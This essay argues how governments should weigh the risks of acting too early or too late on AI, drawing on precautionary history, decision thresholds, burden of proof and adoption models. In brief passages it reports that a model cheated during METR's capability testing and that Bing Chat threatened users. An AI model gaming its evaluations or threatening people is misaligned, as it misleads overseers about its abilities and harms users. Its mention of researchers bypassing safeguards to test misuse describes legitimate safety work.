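Without any emergency, the United States restricted encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can understand it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that the federal government argued encryption software would let criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police. The government restricted exports of the software, proposed that products include a "backdoor" for its own use, and opened a criminal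 investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against sweeping restrictions on AI, so they had reason to choose this example. They don't estimate what the rules cost, which is hard to measure because much of the cost would come from products that companies launched late or never made. The danger was real, since criminals do use encryption. If the policy was a mistake, officials erred by giving too little weight to everyone else's need for security.

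Delay in approving medicines raises the same difficulty, with lives at stake. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use the term "drug lag" for the period when patients abroad can get a useful medicine and Americans cannot. As an invented example, suppose a new drug would save 5,000 lives a year if it is good, but kill 20,000 people before doctors noticed if it is bad. Another year of trials would show which it is. The trials are worth the delay if the chance that the drug is bad is above 20%. Below that, waiting would on average lose more lives than it saves. But an official who approves a bad drug will face its victims and their lawyers, while nobody can identify the people a good drug would have saved during the extra year.

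The FDA was slow to approve food irradiation, which kills insects and bacteria. In 1968 the agency withdrew permission to use it on canned bacon, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses until the early 1980s. A World Health Organization review found in 1981 that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe, and the FDA allowed irradiated spices in 1983, followed over time by fruit, meat and eggs. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiation would exceed the costs by more than two to one, and that treating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. The actual loss from the delay was probably smaller, because many shoppers did not want irradiated food even when they could buy it.

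### How common are false alarms?

All 14 hazards in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection are cases in which governments did too little. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner examined needless precaution for the agency's second volume, building on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

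They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and used journal articles if there were no reviews.

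| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Number |
|---|---:|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms are swine flu, food irradiation, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, and extra maize planted in 1971 as a precaution against a crop disease that did much less damage than officials expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking precautions where they are warranted.

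The count shows that critics of regulation often called risks false alarms without good grounds, including acid rain, air pollution and damage to the ozone layer. It is weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. If half of the 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20, nearly a quarter of the total. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the method labels many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause.

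The definition of a false alarm matters even more, because it covers only rules whose suspected risk did not exist. A rule that costs a hundred times what it saves is not a false alarm as long as it saves something. The encryption controls would not count either, because some criminals do use encryption to avoid detection. For AI, this definition leaves out what is probably the most likely mistake. Few people think that advanced models carry no risk, and the dispute is mostly about whether a particular measure would be worth its cost.

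### What the lists leave out

Anyone who compiles a list of lessons learned too late already knows how each case ended. A researcher who starts from a proven hazard can nearly always find someone who warned of it early. Warnings about harms that never happened are harder to find because people forget them.

Whether precaution saves money depends partly on how many warnings turn out to be right. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are right. Acting on a warning costs £1 billion, and ignoring a correct one costs £10 billion. Acting on all of them costs £100 billion and ignoring them all costs £200 billion, so acting is cheaper. If only five are right, acting on all of them still costs £100 billion, but ignoring them all costs £50 billion. A book about the hazards that proved real would look much the same in both cases. A government could tell which case it was in only by also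 counting the forgotten warnings that proved wrong.

Lost benefits are also hard to count. The more than 4,100 lawsuits that followed the swine flu vaccinations left a detailed record of who claimed to have been harmed and how much the government paid. An online shop that never opened because its owner could not get good encryption leaves no such record, and the owner may never have known what was missing. A list of regulatory mistakes is therefore likely to omit many that prevented something useful.

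The benefits of successful precautions are also hard to see. In the late 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meat, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, a dangerous form of food poisoning, so the government did not ban them. In 1978 it required producers to use less and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the harmful reaction. The amount of nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell by four-fifths. Critics later called the affair one of the great unfounded health scares, perhaps partly because the response worked and nobody can identify the people who avoided cancer as a result. The European Environment Agency lists the ozone layer as a warning heeded too late, while its critics list it as a false alarm.

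Luck also makes the record harder to interpret. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged that all four British governments took a risk in the second half of 2021, because the result would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well or the Omicron variant had been more severe. Ford's vaccination programme, by contrast, was unlucky. Judging such decisions fairly means considering what officials could have known at the time, which takes much more work than looking up how things turned out.

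### When is each mistake worse?

The historical record can't supply a general rate of error, but the cases do suggest what makes lateness or haste expensive.

In the short run, how fast the harm grows matters most. If the harm is steady, each year of delay adds the same amount, and a government can at least weigh that against what it would learn by waiting. But when the harm keeps doubling, the last doubling period can add more harm than all the earlier ones combined. Some misuse of AI could spread this way. Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers, unlike hospitals or banks, can use a new model without first going through a slow process of organisational adoption.

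A long lead time makes this worse. The law in the earlier example needed 30 months from proposal to enforcement. If the monthly number of serious AI-assisted attacks doubles every six months, it will grow 32-fold in that time. A country that can tolerate 320 attacks a month would then have to start work on the law when there are only ten, when the problem will look minor and opponents will call the law an overreaction. If attacks double only every 30 months, the country can wait until there are 160 a month. Shortening the lead time, for instance by training testers before any law requires them, lets a government wait longer for evidence at the same risk.

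Governments have reason to act early when harm would be irreversible and to wait when a rule would be hard to repeal. Hansen and Tickner suggest that officials can catch over-regulation quickly. Officials did so within one winter with swine flu, but about 15 years passed before food irradiation received new approvals. A review date written into the law would limit how long such a mistake lasts, but it could not undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

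Who bears the loss also matters, because a government is likely to err towards whichever loss is harder to see. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually visible and immediate and fall on identifiable parties, while the costs of inaction are vaguer, more widely spread and slower to appear. Companies that must pay for a precaution therefore have a strong reason to resist it, while the people it would protect may not know that they would benefit. With medicines, the pressure can instead favour caution, because officials are blamed for a bad drug, while the patients harmed by a delay are unknown.

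The harm from acting too early also depends on what alternatives people have. Hansen and Tickner argue that acting too early on food irradiation did consumers fairly little harm, because better hygiene could achieve much the same result. Users also lose little when one AI model is held back while similar models remain on sale. They lose far more if that model is the only one that can find the flaws in a hospital's software before criminals do.

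## How much evidence is enough, and who must supply it?

When one mistake would do far more harm than the other, a government should need less evidence to guard against the more harmful one. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in general in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, for example, should take much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

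Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject anything, since they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already considered this answer and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and has judged the evidence good enough to accept it.

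In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas found such judgments much earlier in the research. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. The last group, seven experts working at the request of the paper industry, settled their disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin limits after their 1990 count. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will understate the danger of dioxins, while one who calls them all cancers will overstate it.

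AI testers face similar choices. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. A minister who sees only one of these figures cannot tell whether the testers were trying harder to avoid overstating the model's abilities or understating them.

### A threshold for acting

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, sets out the costs of each choice, and the same reasoning works for policy. Let *C* be the cost of acting when no harm was coming, *L* the loss from failing to act when it was, and *p* the probability of harm. A government that acts loses (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and one that does nothing loses *pL*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

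*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If acting needlessly and failing to act when needed would do equal harm, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that action is needed. If failing to act would do nine times as much harm, the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times as much it is 1%.

The testing law in the earlier example would cost £100 million a year and prevent a disaster costing £10 billion. Here *C* is £100 million and *L* is £9.9 billion, because a government that wrongly did nothing would save the cost of the law. The threshold is 1%, as before. The two advisers, who put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1% and 10%, are on opposite sides of it. If the disaster cost £200 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.05% and both would support the law. If it cost only £500 million, the threshold would be 20% and both would oppose it. People who disagree widely about a probability can still agree on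 a policy if their estimates are on the same side of the threshold.

Like the earlier calculation, the formula assumes the measure works. If the testing law would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 2%. All the costs must also be on one scale, so someone must decide how many pounds of lost income are as bad as a death. The formula treats a loss twice as large as exactly twice as bad, which many people would reject for a catastrophe a country could not recover from. It also needs a single value of *p*, which is often unavailable under deep uncertainty.

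A probability threshold also does not by itself determine how strong a particular piece of evidence must be. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, show that this depends on how common the danger was to begin with. In their example of a tuberculosis test, they hold fixed the harm of missing a case and the harm of diagnosing a healthy person. At the prevalence they use for the United States, about one person in 2,000, a doctor should diagnose the disease only if the test result is at least five times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where nearly one person in 100 had the disease, a doctor should diagnose it even if the result is about three times as likely in a healthy person as in a sick one.

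Nobody knows how common dangerous AI models are. Suppose two ministers agree to act once the probability of danger reaches 1%, but before seeing any test results, one puts it at 0.1% and the other at 0.01%. The first should act on a result that is about ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The second should wait for a result that is about 100 times as likely. Each may well accuse the other of ignoring the evidence, even though both are applying the same standard.

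### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

The argument about standards of evidence became public in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in a committee letter (2024) that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and that the bill largely ignored discrimination and misinformation, for which there was ample evidence. An industry coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024).

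Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", but that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues had proposed in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy".

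Martin Casado (2024) went further in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, where he wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He noted that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. Casado, a venture capitalist, freely admits to a bias (Fortune, 2024).

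Supporters of the bill thought there was already enough evidence to justify what it required. In a *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the four academics called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that developers would not need a licence. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, said in a statement that AI companies themselves acknowledge the risks are real and growing. The newsletter Transformer observed that many of those calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

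Casado is right that only the added danger should count, since a rule on AI cannot prevent harm that people would do anyway with a search engine. But the absence of past disasters is weak evidence when the possible loss is so large that even a small risk would justify acting. As the earlier calculation showed, 30 releases without a catastrophe can't rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per release. Lofgren made a better argument, that the bill relied on safety standards and tests that did not yet exist. If nobody knows how to check a model for catastrophic abilities, a duty to check may cost a lot and prevent little, even if the danger is high.

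### Rules that produce evidence

Opponents of the bill wanted more evidence before any major law, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that much of the missing evidence will not appear unless the law requires it, because companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, such as openly offensive statements, and companies that would be subject to the rules pay for much of the research. A record without disasters can also mislead, since the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

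Casper and colleagues compare the calls for evidence with older campaigns against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside one about SB 1047 from Lofgren and other members of Congress, blank out the topic of each, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect.

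The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to distrust demands for more evidence from companies that would bear a rule's costs. It is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a company with a harmless product would make the same demand. The evidence of harm also differs. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause mass deaths. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* adds that some heads of AI companies, unlike tobacco executives, stress the dangers of their own products, though perhaps to gain influence over the rules.

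Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because a government that knows less gains more from the information these rules provide.

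They list 15 such goals and checked them in February 2025 against the rules of Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table leaves out measures that were only proposed, so it includes none of Brazil's.

| Goal | Fully met | Partly met |
|---|---|---|
| A public institute that studies and tests AI | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | – |
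| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | – |
| Documents on a model's intended use, behaviour and size | EU | China, South Korea |
| Risk assessment by the developer | EU, South Korea | China |
| Risk assessment by an independent body | – | China, EU, South Korea |
| Report on risks and plans to reduce them | EU | China, South Korea |
| Reports on use and effects after release | EU | – |
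| Description of security measures | EU | China |
| Record of computing power used | – | EU |
| Description of shutdown procedures | – | EU |
| Access to these documents, edited for the public and complete for regulators | – | China, EU, South Korea |
| Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its rivals' | – | – |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | – |
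| Incident reports | EU | – |

The EU fully met nine of the goals. Canada, the UK and the US each met only one, by having an institute. Some of this has since changed, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a law that is narrower than SB 1047 and relies mostly on disclosure.

Most of the goals require developers to keep written records. Lawyers often advise companies against recording dangers, because an email in which an engineer expresses concern may help the other side win a lawsuit. A legal duty to keep records removes the advantage of staying silent. If the public and the courts can also read the records, developers have a reason to make sure the records show careful work.

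Bommasani and a larger group of researchers returned to the subject in July 2025. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, he explains that their new paper is about how policy can help produce evidence faster, so that a lack of it does not stop governments from acting. The group acknowledges that tobacco and oil companies used scientific uncertainty to prevent regulation. It wants governments to encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to publish more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. It also proposes legal protection for outside researchers, because testing whether criminals could misuse a model usually means bypassing its safeguards. This breaks most developers' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

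The two camps are now fairly close on information but still differ on whom the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues defend using the computing power or money spent on a model to decide which developers must register, since a mistake would at worst cause some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying on such measures alone, because they are poor guides to danger. Both can be right, since a measure too rough to justify a ban may still be good enough for registration.

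### What information costs

Even rules that only produce information cost something. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how to account for that cost. A doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is very unlikely, treat at once if it is very likely, and order a test only in between. The width of that middle range depends on the test's cost, accuracy and risks.

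Suppose the government in the example can pay £2 million for a test before deciding on the law. The test detects 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. The government passes the law only if the test finds a danger. The table shows the average cost of mistakes plus the price of the test, in millions of pounds.

| Policy | If the chance of disaster is 0.1% | If it is 10% |
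|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 9.9 | 990 |
| Test first | 9.0 | 204.5 |
| Pass the law now | 99.9 | 90 |

The cautious adviser would pass the law now, but would much rather test than do nothing. The sceptical adviser slightly prefers testing to doing nothing, but would oppose a test that cost more than about £2.9 million. Two people whose estimates differ a hundredfold can therefore agree on an information rule if it is cheap enough. Lofgren, for instance, supported SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers while opposing the bill. A registration form is easily cheap enough. An independent assessment of every frontier model might not be, although Casper and colleagues point out that the largest developers have already promised to assess risks.

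Companies also worry that the information they report will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not need protection from facts. Their argument is mostly convincing, but lawmakers can overreact to a frightening report, and a company that reports honestly may suffer more than a rival that keeps quiet.

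A reporting duty can also fail to produce reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, possibly in part because the scope of the duty is unclear.

### Bad evidence and no evidence

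A poor test can do more harm than no test if people trust it too much. Suppose a minister puts the chance of danger at 1%, and a test then finds nothing. If the test detects only 20% of real dangers and has the same 5% rate of false alarms, the chance falls only to about 0.84%. A minister who takes the result as proof of safety and drops other precautions would have done better without the test. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflect a model's general ability, so a developer could raise a model's safety score just by making the model more capable.

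Bommasani's group wants testers to publish the conditions of their work, including who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they could report unfavourable results. These details would help readers judge how much it means when a test finds no problems. Disclosure would not make a weak test stronger, so governments also have to pay for better ones.

Some critics fear that acting on weak evidence would justify almost anything. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many predictions of early AGI rest on stories and improvised models. The threshold formula can be abused in this way. If someone claims that a disaster would cost £100 trillion, a £100 million rule is worth having at a probability of one in a million, and few people could prove that the probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential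 risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that governments do not worry much about an alien invasion.

Part of the answer is to apply the formula to both sides. Someone could just as easily claim that the rule has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a £100 trillion disaster, for instance by stopping someone from building a vital defence. Two such guesses cancel out, so a government needs a reason to believe one more than the other, and nobody can offer one for the alien invasion. The reason can fall well short of proof. It might be a test showing that a model can do one step of an attack, or an account of how the harm would happen that outsiders can examine and try to refute.

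Stronger measures should also require stronger evidence. A plausible account of how harm could happen may justify asking a developer for its test results, because the request is a small burden. Banning the model would require much more evidence, because users lose its benefits if the fear is mistaken.

### Who must prove what

When there is little evidence, whoever has to prove their case usually loses. If developers had to prove that a model is safe, most could not release one, because there have been too few releases to rule out even a fairly large risk of catastrophe. If regulators had to prove that a model is dangerous, they could rarely stop a release before the harm occurred. Critics outside government would find it even harder to prove danger, because they often lack access to the model.

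Laws differ on who must supply the evidence. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and the EU's chemicals law of 2006 bars companies from selling most chemicals in quantity until they have registered safety data. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to justify restrictions. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome measure would be inadequate.

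For AI, it makes sense to split the burden between developers and government. Developers should have to supply the evidence, because they hold the test results and usage records and can produce them most easily. Government should still have to justify any restriction it bases on that evidence. If a developer refuses to hand over the records, the government can reasonably treat the refusal as a reason for caution.

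Courts in the United States and the EU do not require agencies to wait for proof of harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol although the agency could not show that lead from cars had already harmed anyone. The law covered emissions that "will endanger" public health, which the court read as requiring less than actual injury. Four years later, in a case about benzene in workplaces, the Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit because the safety agency had not first shown that the existing one left a significant risk. Under the leading opinion, the agency had to show that such a risk was more likely than not to exist, but did not have to prove it with scientific certainty. Even a small chance of death could count as a significant risk. The opinion suggested that one in a thousand could be significant, while one in a billion clearly was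 not.

The EU's Court of First Instance took a similar approach in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). The Council of the EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it feared resistant bacteria, although the EU's own scientific committee had not found enough evidence to justify a ban. The court upheld the ban. It said that EU institutions may act before a risk is fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that they need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. Officials who depart from expert advice must give scientific reasons of comparable weight.

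Under these rulings, the evidence an agency needs depends on the wording of the law. "Will endanger" allowed the lead limits on evidence that might not have satisfied a stricter phrase. Wording has mattered more in the United States since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. An agency that regulates frontier models under an old or vague law may therefore lose in court even if its science is good.

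Elected bodies should write that standard, because the threshold depends on how much the public minds each mistake. Toxicologists and AI testers have no special authority on that question. Legislators have no special wisdom about it either, and companies lobby them, but voters can see what they decided and remove them. Douglas mentions one such standard: US regulators treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as acceptable for some chemicals. Nobody can measure AI's dangers that precisely, but a legislature could still say which harms it most wants to prevent, what kind of evidence lets an agency demand information, and what stronger evidence lets the agency block a release.

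## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

The threshold formula compares acting now with never acting, but governments can usually also decide later with better evidence. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what they would learn in the meantime and which mistakes they could still correct.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about wild land. A government that preserves a natural area can still develop it next year, but if it develops the area and then discovers how much people valued it, it cannot restore the wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that a government that ignores the chance to learn will be too quick to develop, even if it cares only about the average result and not about risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same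 year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), and called it the "irreversibility effect". Option value is the extra value of preserving the area that comes from being able to use what the government learns later.

Here is an invented example for AI. A government is deciding whether to use a new AI system throughout its public services. Full deployment brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. But there is a probability *p* that the system is harmful, in which case full deployment also does damage of 100 that nobody can undo. On average, deploying now is worth

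20 − 100*p*.

Suppose that by waiting one period the government would learn for certain whether the system is harmful. It would then deploy only a safe system, and would get one period of benefits instead of two. Waiting is worth

10(1 − *p*).

Waiting is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. A government that ignored the chance to learn would deploy whenever *p* was below 20%, because 20 − 100*p* is then positive. At 15%, it would deploy even though deploying now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 8.5. As with the threshold for acting, advisers can disagree widely about the chance of harm, putting it at 12% and 60%, and still agree to wait.

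The value of waiting depends on the government learning something during the delay. Suppose instead that the harm shows up only when people use the system. After waiting, the government would still face a 15% chance of harm, but with only one period of benefits left, so deploying would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. The government would therefore never deploy, and waiting would be worth nothing.

A small pilot avoids this problem. At one-tenth scale, it brings a benefit of 1 in the first period and does damage of 10 if the system is harmful, which makes the average damage 1.5. If the pilot reveals whether the system is harmful, the government can stop a harmful system and expand a safe one, which adds 8.5 on average and brings the total to 8 (1 − 1.5 + 8.5).

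| Choice, if the chance of harm is 15% | Average value |
|---|---:|
| Deploy fully now | 5 |
| Wait, if time alone reveals the truth | 8.5 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the truth | 0 |
| Run a pilot at one-tenth scale that reveals the truth | 8 |

Real pilots miss some harms. If this one detected only a fraction *q* of harms, and the government expanded deployment whenever the pilot found none, the pilot would be worth 12*q* − 4. It would have to detect at least three-quarters of harms to be as good as deploying everywhere at once. A trial in a few hospitals may well reveal that a system misreads certain scans, but it is much less likely to reveal that doctors who rely on the system for ten years lose the ability to read scans themselves.

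### Rules that are hard to repeal

The same reasoning can favour waiting before passing a law. Suppose an AI system already in use does harm worth 10 a period, and a law would prevent this harm for two periods. Suppose also that Parliament could not repeal the law, and that with probability *p* it would be a mistake because it would also block benefits worth 50 a period. Passing the law now is worth 20 − 100*p*, and waiting one period to learn whether it is a mistake is worth 10(1 − *p*). These are the same formulas as before, so at a 15% chance of a mistake Parliament should wait.

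When *p* is 15%, an expiry date makes it worth acting immediately, provided that Parliament really would let a bad law lapse. If the law lapses after one period unless Parliament renews it, a mistake does 50 in harm instead of 100. The expected benefit is 10 − 50*p* in the first period, and renewing only a good law adds another 10(1 − *p*). The total is 11, compared with 8.5 for waiting and 5 for a permanent law.

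Often both the harm and the rule are partly irreversible. With pollution, for example, some damage to nature is permanent, but money spent on preventing it can't be recovered either. Even an awkward testing law for frontier models, however, is easier to undo than the release of a dangerous open-weight model. This is a good argument for the law if it would prevent such releases. If it would only drive companies abroad, as Reynolds fears, it would preserve no options and might remove some.

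### How fast should rollout go?

A model with two periods and a single decision leaves out that governments can let AI into some parts of the economy before others, and that the technology keeps improving while they decide. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

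In this model, a sector should switch once the extra output it would gain in a year exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss is the value today of everything the sector would forgo if it were stuck. In an example from the paper's first version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) set *μ*, *λ* and *η* at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. Because the loss continues indefinitely, it equals 50 years' output even in the least dangerous sector. At the outset, the sector should therefore switch only if the new technology is at least 25% more productive.

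As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls, reaching about 8% after 20 years. The safest sectors therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones switch only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If output grows by 2% a year with the old technology, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one brings 2.6% growth and almost 60 when it brings 3.8%.

Surprisingly, a better technology should take longer to spread, for two reasons. The possible damage grows with its capabilities, and when a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little in comparison. But the delay applies mainly to the dangerous sectors. With the same figures, the formula has the safest sectors starting after about nine years if the technology improves quickly and about 18 if it improves slowly.

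Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They may adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector could correct this in theory, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the possible damage. Banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen is cruder, but can still help.

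The 40-year figure is only an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values of their inputs are hugely uncertain. Their model also starts from an economy in which nobody uses the new technology, whereas AI is already widely used. A more basic weakness is its assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed this mainly for simplicity, and it favours delay because people can then learn just as much while they wait.

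*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) examines what happens without that assumption. It compares "lab learning", in which research reveals harm without any adoption, with "learning by doing", in which the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a period, does damage of 50 a period if it is harmful, and can be withdrawn at any time. Ignoring discounting, a government that learns nothing from using AI should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 20%. At 30%, full adoption loses 5 on average in the first period. But if use reveals whether AI is harmful, the government can withdraw harmful AI and keep safe AI, which is worth 7 on average in the second period. The average total is then 2, so adopting AI to find out is better than not adopting it. With these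 figures, this holds as long as the chance of harm is below one in three.

The table gives Gans's results on how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An "optimistic" government would adopt AI even if it could learn nothing more, and a "pessimistic" one would not.

| How people learn about harm | If adoption can be reversed | If adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
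| Only from use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
| From research alone | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

When governments cannot undo adoption, the chance to learn from use therefore moves both optimistic and pessimistic ones towards a limited first step. An optimistic government holds back in case AI proves harmful, and a pessimistic one may allow limited use to find out whether it is safe. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) accordingly recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) likewise propose a two-stage policy in which a regulator can require a limited trial before release.

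Gans's model has the opposite weakness to Acemoglu and Lensman's. In his model, full adoption reveals any harm within one period, in time for the government to respond. Many harms take longer to appear. People used asbestos for decades before governments acted, and wider use in that time mostly meant more victims. The model is even less suited to a catastrophe that nobody survives to learn from, and Gans is mainly concerned with familiar dangers such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

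The better assumption depends on the system. Gans argues that laboratory tests work best when what is being tested behaves the same way in real life, as with many drugs and physical products. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it. A test of AI in schools could instead overstate the harm, by detecting that students lose motivation but missing the later benefits of personal tutoring.

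### Speed limits

The companies that build AI usually know more about it than the regulator does, and the calculations so far leave this out. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The company learns as it scales up and as time passes, and it may know things that the regulator does not. It also has more to gain from success, or less to lose from failure, than society does. The regulator can use taxes, limits or both.

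They find that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit. It caps use of the technology at the level it would choose given the evidence so far, and revises the cap as more evidence arrives. For example, it might let an AI system diagnose 10% of patients this year, and 30% next year if doctors report no serious errors. A company that has privately noticed a problem could stay at 5%. Society would also want to hold back whenever the company does, because the company is more willing than society to take risks.

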